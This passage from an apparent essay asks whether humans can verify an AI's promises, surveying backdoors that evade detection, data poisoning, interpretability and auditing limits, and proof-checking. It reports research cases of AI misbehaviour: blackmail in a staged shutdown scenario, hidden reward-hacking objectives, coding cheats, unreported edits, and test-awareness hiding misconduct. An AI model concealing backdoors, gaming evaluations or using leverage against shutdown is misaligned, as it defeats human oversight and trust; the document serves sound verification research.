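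Statistical undetectability also limits what the backdoor can do. Any property, even one that no reader could check, is almost equally common in backdoored and honestly trained networks. If 99% of honestly trained networks would keep a certain promise on every input, then nearly 99% of the backdoored ones would too. The trainer therefore cannot use this method to make a network break a promise that honest networks of the same type would keep. All networks that meet the three conditions contain pairs of inputs that they confuse, and the secret only lets the trainer find them. The computational backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Kalavasis and colleagues don't have this limit, because two networks can behave differently even if no efficient test reveals it.

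### Backdoors that defenders can recover or remove

The people who plant a backdoor often cannot set the weights or random numbers directly. They may only be able to poison the training data, that is, to add examples that teach the network to misbehave when it sees a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this method cannot create a trigger rule that is easy for the attacker to install and infeasible for a defender to work out. The proof covers attacks in which the rule reaches the network only through the labels on the training examples, which mark each one as a trigger or not:

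1. The attacker trains a network on a number of labelled examples, and the network learns to recognise new triggers.
2. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from those examples.
3. A defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.
4. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot install it in this way either.

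Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the backdoor responded whenever the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacked models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than chance, although the attacked models had memorised most of their training examples.

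The theorem assumes the defender has a supply of correctly labelled triggers, which may be the hardest thing to get. Kaneko also tried to obtain examples from the attacked model, using an existing tool for discovering triggers. This worked well when the trigger was a combination of up to eight secret strings, but mostly failed with ten. The tool was also given the exact phrase the backdoor would make the model produce. An AI that is waiting for humans to lose the power to enforce a deal may never give them an example of the behaviour they are looking for.

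An AI that designs its own program could write the weights directly, as well as poisoning labels. Kaneko cites work by Andis Draguns and others (2024), who built cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights so that even somebody who has the weights cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor. Like the scrambled password, this hides the trigger, which is a weaker result than hiding that a backdoor exists.

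In a 2024 paper that Kaneko summarises, Paul Christiano and three co-authors studied an attacker who can choose the backdoored function directly. The defender only has to flag a trigger when it arrives, not find the backdoor in advance. The paper shows that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. If iO is possible, however, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of practical size. Both this paper and Kaneko's work link the defender's chances to how learnable the function is. Someone also has to keep running a defence that screens inputs, and humans may no longer be able to do that when the AI has to keep its promise.

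Another approach is to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues considered adding random noise to every input before the network processes it, which can mask a very small change planted in the input. The defender must know roughly how large the planted change is, and a trainer who knows what noise to expect can plan around it. They also considered training the network a little further, but showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive this. In a 2025 paper that Kaneko also cites, Goldwasser and others develop methods for removing backdoors without detecting them.

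Removal could help the people who control the network and decide which version runs. It would be less useful to humans bargaining with an AI that runs on its own machines, because they would need assurance that the AI had switched to the cleaned version. Adding noise would not help much if the trigger were a large and obvious change, such as humans losing control of the AI's hardware.

### When a reader can refuse

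Some programs can hide what they do from any efficient reader, if certain assumptions hold. An AI's promise is therefore uncheckable only if humans have to accept such a program. They do not have to when they are given source code, because they can insist that it be plain.

A commenter on *AGI Ruin* made a similar proposal, to fail any model in which a reader detects encryption. The commenter withdrew it because an AI could run the reader's detection tool on itself and use encryption only if the tool found none. This is the same trick as the program G from the halting problem, and it shows that no tool can always detect encryption correctly. But a reader who accepts only plain code doesn't need to detect encryption. A program that contains a copy of the detection tool and a hidden routine that depends on the tool's result isn't plain, so the reader can reject it without knowing whether the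 routine will ever run.

A program whose dishonesty is undetectable looks like an honest one, so refusing every unreadable program is practical only where honest programs are readable. Trained weights are unreadable even when nobody has tried to hide anything, so a human who refused all unreadable weights would have to refuse every AI of the current type.

That does not prove that ordinary weights can conceal a backdoor from every efficient reader. The white-box theorems cover networks with random features, obfuscated networks, and networks with a fixed random first layer. None applies to a large language model trained in the usual way and released without obfuscation. No one has proved that checking such a model is impossible, and researchers may yet find a reliable method, but human readers do not yet have one that would let them approve the weights.

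### Access to the training process

In the discussion under *AGI Ruin*, Evan Hubinger argued that even with arbitrarily good tools for looking inside a model, no one can verify that it is safe without access to its training process. His example was a deceptive model that influences its own training to hide its deception cryptographically from anyone who inspects only the finished weights.

Hubinger (2022) suspects something similar in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. He distinguishes understanding a chosen part of a model from establishing that something exists nowhere in it, and verifying a commitment usually requires the latter. Establishing absence is especially difficult if the model is trying to avoid detection, because it might behave well until something very strange happens and hardly think about deception before then. Hubinger thinks it may be possible to catch such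 a model only during training, when its planning first develops and it has not yet learned to hide that planning.

His reasoning shows how observing the training could be enough, but not that every other method must fail. The stronger claim, that verification is impossible without access to the training, has been proved only for the types of network that the white-box theorems cover, and only under cryptographic assumptions. It is also uncertain whether a model could steer its own training precisely enough to encrypt its plans. Kaneko's theorem rules out one way to do this, because labels alone cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

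Goldwasser and colleagues' work supports Hubinger's point but suggests that he asks for too little. In their white-box construction, the reader can see all the training data and all the random numbers and still not detect the backdoor. So a complete record of the training is not enough. The reader needs some control over the random choices, or proof that the trainer made them fairly. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to provide this. The reader could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

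The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure correctly. With known methods, this takes considerably more computation than the training itself. These methods also require the trainer and the reader to agree on the procedure beforehand, which is difficult if the reader is relying on the trainer's expertise. Even a perfect proof would show only that nobody had tampered with the training. Correctly run training can still produce a network that doesn't behave as promised, so the reader would need separate evidence about what this kind of training produces.

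Humans can best meet these conditions when they train the AI themselves, because they can choose the data and the random numbers and watch the model as it develops. They lose this advantage once the AI retrains or redesigns itself out of their sight, and they don't have it with an AI that somebody else built. Two superintelligences from rival laboratories would have the same difficulty with each other, since neither took part in the other's training.

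## Trained weights that contain no readable decision procedure

Even if humans train an AI themselves, with honest data and fair random numbers, they still have to find out what the training produced. They can copy the AI's weights and the software that runs them, which gives them its complete program. But nobody wrote most of that program, and it contains no line where they could read what the AI will do.

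### The same rule in code and in weights

Suppose an AI promises that any payment from the reserve will go to humans. A programmer could enforce this with a few lines of code:

```
if draws_on_reserve and not paid_to_humans:
    block()
else:
    allow()
```

Anyone who knows a little programming can see which payments this blocks. A small neural network can apply the same rule. It has two inputs, each 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and three ReLU units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and its own constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's output by the weight in the last column, adds the three products and subtracts 0.2. It blocks the payment if the total is above zero.

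| | Draws on reserve | Paid to humans | Constant | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit 1** | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **Unit 2** | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| **Unit 3** | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

A payment from the reserve to anyone other than humans scores 0.71, so the network blocks it. The network allows payments from the reserve to humans (−0.54), from elsewhere to humans (−1.24), and from elsewhere to anyone other than humans (−0.30).

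The network and the code behave identically, yet none of the network's 13 numbers means "and not paid to humans". If the number at the bottom right changes from −0.4 to 0.4, a payment from the reserve to humans scores 0.18, and the network blocks every payment from the reserve, including those to humans. To make the same change in the code, somebody would have to delete the words "and not paid_to_humans", which a reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing. In the table, only a minus sign disappears, and a reader has to recalculate the scores to find out whether it matters.

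A single unit with weights 1 and −1 would also implement this rule and would be much easier to understand. But training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to improve the network's results, not its readability, and many different sets of weights give equally good results.

Large models have too many weights for anyone to read. At one weight a second, without breaks, a person would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion weights. Fifty people would still need more than 630 years, though they could read a million lines of code in a few weeks. A computer can go through a trillion weights in minutes, so length alone would not stop people who have computers, but they would also need to know what the computer should look for.

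### How one unit can serve several concepts

A network's activations are the numbers its units output for a particular input. Networks mostly use distributed representations, in which each concept is a pattern of activations across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. A reader therefore generally can't label each unit with a single concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers think representations are distributed partly because models represent more concepts than they have units, which is called superposition.

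For example, a network with two units can represent three concepts by giving each one its own pair of activations:

- "Reserve" is (1, 0).
- "Humans" is (−0.5, 0.87).
- "Test" is (−0.5, −0.87).

To detect a concept, a later layer multiplies the current activations by that concept's pair, adds the two products, and treats a negative result as zero. If only "reserve" is present, this correctly gives 1 for "reserve" and 0 for the others. If "reserve" and "humans" are both present, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two registers at half strength. If all three concepts are present, their activations cancel out and the later layer detects nothing.

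A network can tolerate these errors if the three concepts rarely occur together. But a reader who watches only the first unit sees it respond to all three concepts and cannot tell what it represents. To verify a promise, even a reader who knows all three patterns has to work out what happens when they overlap, because the promise has to hold in unusual combinations of circumstances too.

### What circuit tracing can explain

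Lindsey and colleagues tried to make Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, more readable. They trained a replacement for its neuron layers that imitates them using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas or a planned rhyme. For a given prompt, the researchers can trace which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

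When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the features for Dallas activated the features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model takes the intermediate step of identifying Texas.

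Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model does not reproduce the original exactly, so each diagram includes error terms that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which move information between words, without explaining how the original arrived at them.

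Each diagram also describes only one prompt, while a commitment covers far more than that. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method would quite likely miss computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem with it should reduce suspicion only slightly.

Sparse autoencoders, a related method, also break activations into features. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that detectors built on these features were worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests that differed from their training examples. Linear probes are much simpler detectors that take a weighted sum of the activations. Features that people can label may therefore leave out information that a safety check needs.

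Finding circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, also has theoretical limits. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable in the worst case, even for networks made of plain stacked layers. Many remain intractable when an approximate answer is enough, although some more modest questions are easier. Like the earlier hardness results, these limits apply to AI readers as well as humans.

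### Reading the words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which looks for concepts that a model could put into words. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculate which pattern of activations makes the model more likely, on average across 1,000 sample texts, to produce that token immediately or later. They can then describe the model's activations at any point as a ranked list of words.

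The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that these patterns capture. They argue that it works like a shared workspace that many processes in the model can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the human brain, which adjusts posture without our noticing but makes a plan to go shopping available for thought and speech.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". In another test, they asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" while the model was copying the sentence.

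The method can also reveal reasoning that bears on whether to trust a model. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival" before the model wrote anything. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested the model had recognised the scenario as a test.

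The researchers then removed the patterns for words like these from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused on ethical grounds in most runs, but its good behaviour in the original test had partly depended on recognising the test. Humans who rely on similar tests before handing over power could be badly misled.

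The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and typically about 25 of its patterns are active at a time. This small share still matters to the model's answers. When one concept was replaced with another using only the part inside the J-space, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when using only the part outside.

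However, the model can act on information that the lens does not show. When the researchers asked it to continue a sentence that required an adjective, it supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked it to name the part of speech. The researchers do not claim that all harmful reasoning passes through the J-space, and they suggest that a well-practised bad habit might bypass it. The lens also has trouble with concepts that have no single-token name in the vocabulary. So a reader who finds no sign of a plan to break a promise cannot conclude that the model will keep it.

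### Audits of models with a hidden objective

Researchers can test this more directly by planting an objective in a model and asking people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They taught it that reward models favour odd habits, such as recommending bottled water or putting chocolate in recipes. The model learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, and to hide this aim from users. It also adopted habits that the training had never rewarded.

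Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging for humans who train an AI and keep the records, but not for those who can only talk to one. One team's failure is weak evidence about what queries can achieve. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their results do not show what people could do with the weights alone, which may be all they have if an AI has retrained itself.

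Lindsey and colleagues later looked inside the same model and found features for reward-model biases that were active whenever it was acting as an assistant, whatever the subject. The model had a habit of adding a second, rhyming poem about the task when asked for a poem. Suppressing the bias features in one example reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. But the model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes relied mostly on separate pathways, so a reader who found only the general objective would have missed part of what produced that behaviour.

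The Jacobian lens also revealed the objective on ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 readings for the altered model but never for a comparison model without the objective. The researchers already knew which words to look for, so this was not a blind audit.

They did something similar with a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared often in the altered versions and hardly ever in the original. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem in any version. An auditor therefore has to examine the model in the right kind of situation, and humans may be unable to stage one in which they have lost control.

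*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that might help, in which the auditor trains a limited number of the model's parameters a little further on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled experiments, this exposed hidden behaviours even when the auditor did not know what triggered them, and the prompts and answers did not need to resemble the behaviour closely. The paper does not compare the method with other auditing methods.

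*AuditBench* (2026) allows such comparisons. It gives an AI investigator different tools for examining models with planted behaviours. Some tools only change how the investigator questions the model, for example by posing as different users, while others read or alter the model's activations.

All these experiments measure how often an auditor finds a behaviour that researchers planted, not whether an auditor can establish that nothing is hidden. An AI that meant to cheat could also design its weights to defeat known auditing methods, as people who plant backdoors already try to do.

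### Whether written reasoning can replace readable code

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. Humans can read this text, but they cannot assume that it describes the model's decision procedure, because it is part of the program's output and can differ from the computation that determines what the model does.

Lindsey and colleagues found one such difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model already had a target answer to a problem, and its written working appeared to lead up to that answer. They traced the model's features and found that it had worked backwards from the answer and made up an intermediate value that would produce it.

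Models can also leave things out of their output. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool returned an incorrect value, and the model replaced it with the correct one without mentioning the change. The lens showed "secret" just after the incorrect value appeared. In another experiment, researchers wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer, choosing the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

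Models may need to write down their more complicated plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem silently while holding another concept in mind. When its J-space was suppressed, it could still speak fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. If silent reasoning stays this limited, an AI planning an elaborate deception might leave traces in its written reasoning. But an AI doesn't need an elaborate plan to keep quiet about a promise and later fail to pay.

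Developers cannot count on the written reasoning staying informative, either. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Even complete and honest reasoning covers only the decision the AI is making now.

### Whether a promise survives into the next version

Training that changes a model's weights can also change its commitments, sometimes unevenly. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the cheating model safety training, it behaved well in ordinary conversations but still misbehaved as a coding agent. An inspector who checked only the conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

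The researchers who developed the Jacobian lens also changed a model's conduct without training that conduct directly. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it on suitable reflections. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug and now had to report on its work. On a scale from 0 for full honesty to 1 for presenting the invented bug as real, the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. This training made the model's reports more honest, but further training could also weaken a commitment that nobody meant to change.

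Humans can easily check whether the weights have changed by comparing the file with an earlier copy, much as CliqueBot would. But the researchers also changed the improved model's behavior without changing its weights. While the model was running, they removed the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection from its activations, and its score went back up to 0.22. Comparing files would not have detected this, so a reader also needs to check the software around the weights.

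An AI can behave differently with the same weights and software when its input changes. The blackmail scenario suggests that a model may act differently when it does not think it is being tested. An agent that keeps notes adds to its own input every day, and in ten years those notes might lead it to a different decision about the reserve. To verify a promise, humans have to establish that the AI will keep it whatever its memory comes to contain.

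The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* makes the more radical argument that an AI's promise may not bind the superintelligence it later becomes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI might sincerely want to keep its word, especially if training has taught it to talk like an honourable human and that way of talking still largely controls what it does. They expect that control to fail once the AI becomes superintelligent, so they regard the later AI as a different person.

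They compare this to the way most adults do not feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four. They warn against taking the analogy too far, but think one part of it is sound. The mature AI will decide whether the promise binds it, with far more knowledge than the AI that made it.

An AI might design its successor, whereas the four-year-old in the analogy does not design the adult. The AI could copy a short spending routine into its successor, but a commitment that depends on trained weights may have no separate part to copy. The AI would then have to train its successor to keep the commitment and check whether the training had worked, which is the same problem its human makers had. It might be better at this than they were, but humans would need some way to confirm that.

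This argument applies only to deals that let the AI change. If humans could make sure that the AI kept the same weights and never handed its power to a successor, they would only have to understand the current version. But in the deal that Yudkowsky and Soares consider, humans let the AI grow into a superintelligence.

### Translating a network into something readable

If humans can't read ordinary weights, they could ask for a readable version, and the replacement that Lindsey and colleagues built is a step toward one. An AI could agree to run a replacement like this instead of its original network, so that humans would be reading the program that makes its decisions. At present, the AI would lose some of its abilities because the replacement is not an exact copy. The attention layers would also still need explaining.

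The replacement is also very large. Checking its 30 million features would take one reader about 570 years, at one minute per feature and with the working hours assumed earlier for reading code. That estimate excludes the connections between features, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model even in 2024.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a translation into a type of program that mathematicians already know how to analyse. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each token, with a number attached to every move. The method starts from a transformer with a single layer:

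1. Rewrite the transformer's attention calculation as one that reads the tokens in order and keeps running totals.
2. Make a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length.
3. Fill in each cell with the output for that beginning followed by that ending.
4. Look for a small number of patterns that account for the whole table. These determine the automaton's states and moves.

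If a small enough set of patterns reproduces the table exactly, the automaton matches the original on every text up to the chosen length. Otherwise, the automaton approximates the original, and the method can bound the error.

The table grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, it has about 6 billion billion cells. A computer that filled in a billion cells a second would need about 200 years to finish. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried the method on any real-world transformer because it requires too much computation.

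Their guarantee for texts of every length also assumes that texts beyond the chosen length are rare, and it measures total error by weighting each text by its probability. An automaton could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong about a rare text that makes the network violate its commitment.

Learning a readable program from scratch may be easier than extracting one from a network. Jiang and colleagues used a checker for the small language C-RASP to show that some transformer-like programs are easy to verify. They also search for programs that fit a set of examples. The search starts with a simple program, makes small random changes, and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. When they also required the program to satisfy a partial specification, the search found no fully accurate program for 7 of 18 test languages within its 300-second limit. The tasks included recognising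 texts that contain more of one letter than another.

A program found this way may behave differently from a trained network on inputs outside the examples. Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations from transformers into C-RASP work only for certain idealised transformers. A verified program therefore supports a promise only if the AI runs that program, and programs this simple cannot do most of what makes an AI useful.

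The parties could also build a new system to carry out the deal. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences might jointly supervise the construction of a third that both trust, and hand over power to it in small steps. Both AIs would understand the new system in detail. Humans could join such a project on equal terms only if they understood the design as well as the AI did. If the new system were another large trained network, they would again have to rely on weights they could not read.

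## Proofs that a small trusted checker can verify

Premise 4 is that humans have no tools they can trust to check an AI's program. The best reply is that the AI could supply a proof along with the program. Finding the proof may take a superintelligence, but checking it is routine, because each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A short piece of software can do it, and the result doesn't depend on whether the AI is honest.

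### Code that arrives with a proof

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked out this idea for someone who receives a program from a stranger and wants to run it safely:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, which states exactly what the program may do.
2. The supplier sends a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver's own software reads the program and derives a logical statement from it, called the verification condition. If this statement has a proof, the program obeys the policy.
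4. A checker tests whether the supplier's proof is a valid proof of that statement.
5. If it is, the receiver can run the program any number of times without further checks.

Suppose an AI manages an account and promises that the balance will never fall below 100 units, which are the humans' reserve. All spending goes through this routine:

```
if balance - amount >= 100:
    balance = balance - amount
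```

The policy is that if the balance is at least 100 before the routine runs, it is at least 100 afterwards. Let *b* be the balance at the start and *a* the amount. The program can take two paths, and the verification condition has a part for each:

- **The test succeeds.** If *b* ≥ 100 and *b* − *a* ≥ 100, then *b* − *a* ≥ 100.
- **The test fails.** If *b* ≥ 100 and *b* − *a* < 100, then *b* ≥ 100.

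In both parts the conclusion is already one of the assumptions, so the proof takes two lines, and it covers every possible balance and amount. Because each run preserves the condition, an account that starts with at least 100 units will still have at least that many after any number of runs.

A dishonest AI might change the first line to `if balance >= 100`. The receiver's software would then derive a different statement for the first path, that if *b* ≥ 100, then *b* − *a* ≥ 100. This is false, since spending 80 from a balance of 150 leaves 70. Neither the old proof nor any new one can therefore be a valid proof of it. Necula points out that tampering with the code or the proof usually makes the check fail, and that if the check succeeds anyway, the altered program is safe too. The receiver therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the code or the proof.

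In practice, Necula's proofs established that a program reads only the memory it has permission to read. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied the method to packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking a filter's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was needed only once. *Validating the Safety Proofs* describes the checker as about five pages of C code and notes that any programmer who distrusted it could easily write another. The proofs were about three times as long as the code they described.

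These filters contained no loops. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a condition that stays true every time the loop repeats, and Necula thought finding invariants was the main difficulty. He doubted the method would work for programs of realistic size unless compilers produced the proofs.

### What people have proved about real software

Since then, people have written proofs for some substantial programs. One is seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what other programs can access. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Later proofs showed that seL4 stops programs from altering or reading each other's data without permission.

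That property could be useful in a deal with an AI. If an AI of any size runs on top of such a kernel and has no permission to touch the reserve, the kernel blocks its access, and nobody has to read the AI's weights. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly.

CompCert addresses one of those assumptions. It is a compiler, a program that translates source code into the instructions a processor runs. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that its translations preserve the behaviour of the source code. The proof took about 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq (then called Coq) and three person-years. In 2011 a team at the University of Utah tested C compilers with millions of random programs. They found translation errors in every other compiler they tested, but none in the parts of CompCert covered by the proof after six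 years of processor time.

At seL4's rate, a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years to verify. That estimate is becoming less relevant because AIs can now write formal proofs. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing Rocq proof about a Turing machine puzzle, and that 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. Humans had already divided the problem into lemmas, which is a large part of the work, but an AI able to bargain with humanity could presumably do that too.

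### Questioning a stronger prover

Some honest programs probably have no short written proof. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a written proof to a book, because the reader cannot ask it questions. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks random questions of a powerful prover that may be lying.

The sum-check protocol illustrates this. Suppose a program has two yes-or-no inputs, *x* and *y*, and violates its commitment only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The formula *x*(1 − *y*) equals 1 for that input and 0 for the other three, so the sum of its four values is the number of violations. The true sum is 1, but a dishonest prover claims it is 0. The prover and the checker both calculate with remainders after division by 101, which lets *x* and *y* take any value from 0 to 100.

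1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of *y*, written as a formula in *x*. The true formula is simply *x*. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends a false formula whose values add up to 0, such as the constant 0.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 37. The prover is now committed to a total of 0 at *x* = 37, where the true total is 37.
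3. The verifier asks for the formula in *y* at *x* = 37. The true one is 37(1 − *y*), which would again expose the lie, so the prover sends the constant 0.
4. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 58, and works out *x*(1 − *y*) independently. The remainder is 12, the prover's formula gives 0, and the verifier rejects the claim.

Each formula is a straight line, and two different lines agree on at most one of the 101 values. A lie therefore goes undetected at most about 2% of the time, and replacing 101 with a larger prime makes the chance negligible. This saves no work with two inputs, but with 64 inputs the conversation takes 64 rounds, while trying every combination of inputs takes 18 billion billion runs. More complicated programs need more complicated formulas, but the verifier still evaluates the program's formula at only one point.

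In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the input, including whether a circuit ever violates a commitment. But the prover has to know the totals, and for some circuits even a superintelligence may not be able to calculate them. So an honest AI still has to choose a program it can analyse.

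Interactive proofs are unusually well suited to a human facing a superintelligence because they hold against provers with unlimited computing power. The verifier relies only on random numbers that the prover cannot predict. Many of the fastest practical systems are "arguments", which hold only against provers with limited computing power, usually because cheating would require solving a hard cryptographic problem. A human who relied on an argument would have to guess which problems a superintelligence can solve.

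The theory also assumes that the verifier performs every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier who makes mistakes. When a promise has an exact mathematical statement, humans can avoid this problem by using a simple program as the verifier.

Promises whose fulfilment depends on human judgement are harder to verify. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings the verifier cannot inspect. They cite a proof that no interactive method works efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle. They construct methods for computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can spot-check these answers, and the number of questions it asks grows with the inverse of that fraction (100 if the fraction is 1%)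 instead of with the total number of answers.

Promises are often not robust in this way. Suppose humans want to confirm that none of an AI's million decisions harmed them unfairly. One bad decision changes the answer from yes to no, so the answer depends on every judgement, and spot checks would probably miss a single bad one.

### Models that prove their own answers

A model can also learn to prove that each of its answers is correct. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call such a model self-proving in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). After giving an answer, it must convince a fixed verifier, which people have designed for the task and proved reliable. The model succeeds on most questions, but for every question, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer from any model, however powerful, is small and known.

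*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* describes a transformer trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53, and the coefficients 1 and −1 are enough to prove it. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 53, so no common divisor is larger. The verifier accepted the model's proofs 96% of the time, according to a summary of the paper in Paper Notes. In the other cases, the user gets no verified answer but isn't misled.

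An AI could use this method to prove that each payment leaves the reserve intact before the payment goes through. Nobody would have to understand how the AI chose the payment. Each proof covers only one payment, so the guarantee lasts only as long as something runs the verifier and blocks unproved payments. A proof about the AI's program would cover its future decisions.

The verifier also needs an exact definition of a correct answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that learn their task, which might work with less exact definitions, but humans would then have to trust another trained network.

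### How far proofs reach for trained networks

None of this produces a proof about an ordinary language model's weights. The verifiers in the yearly competition mostly prove narrow properties of much smaller networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) examines whether understanding how a network works reduces the computation needed for proofs about it. The networks in that paper were transformers with one attention layer, trained to pick the largest number from a short list.

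A computer can prove how accurately a network finds the largest number in a list by running it on every possible list. With four places in the list and 64 possible numbers for each, that takes about 17 million runs. Someone who knows how the network works can cover many lists with a single calculation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program uses an explanation of the network to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher minimum for less computation. A false explanation can make the guarantee weaker but not false, so humans could safely accept explanations from an AI they didn't trust.

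The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation accounts for only part of what the weights do, and the rest looks like noise. The proof must assume that this noise causes the largest possible error at every step, and these errors accumulate until the guarantee is worthless. A large model has many more steps and far more unexplained detail. Gross and colleagues did not attempt proofs for the other kinds of layer that language models use.

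Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proofs took about 30% as long to run as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress on toy problems, but even 99.9% accuracy on 17 million lists would allow almost 17,000 failures, and one of them could be the trigger.

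For now, humans can hope for a proof about a separate program that carries out a promise or keeps the AI away from the reserve, but not about the AI's own weights. Even with such a proof, they have to trust the mechanism, meaning the checker and everything it runs on. They also have to trust the context, which means trusting that the theorem captures what they care about and that the program it describes controls what happens. They can inspect and test the mechanism, but judging the context takes general knowledge of the world that no checker supplies.

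### Errors in the checker

Rocq and Lean are proof assistants, which combine a language for writing proofs with software for checking them. A small program called the kernel makes the final check. A soundness error in a kernel lets it accept a proof of something false. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, one such error can let a dishonest AI "prove" that it will keep any promise.

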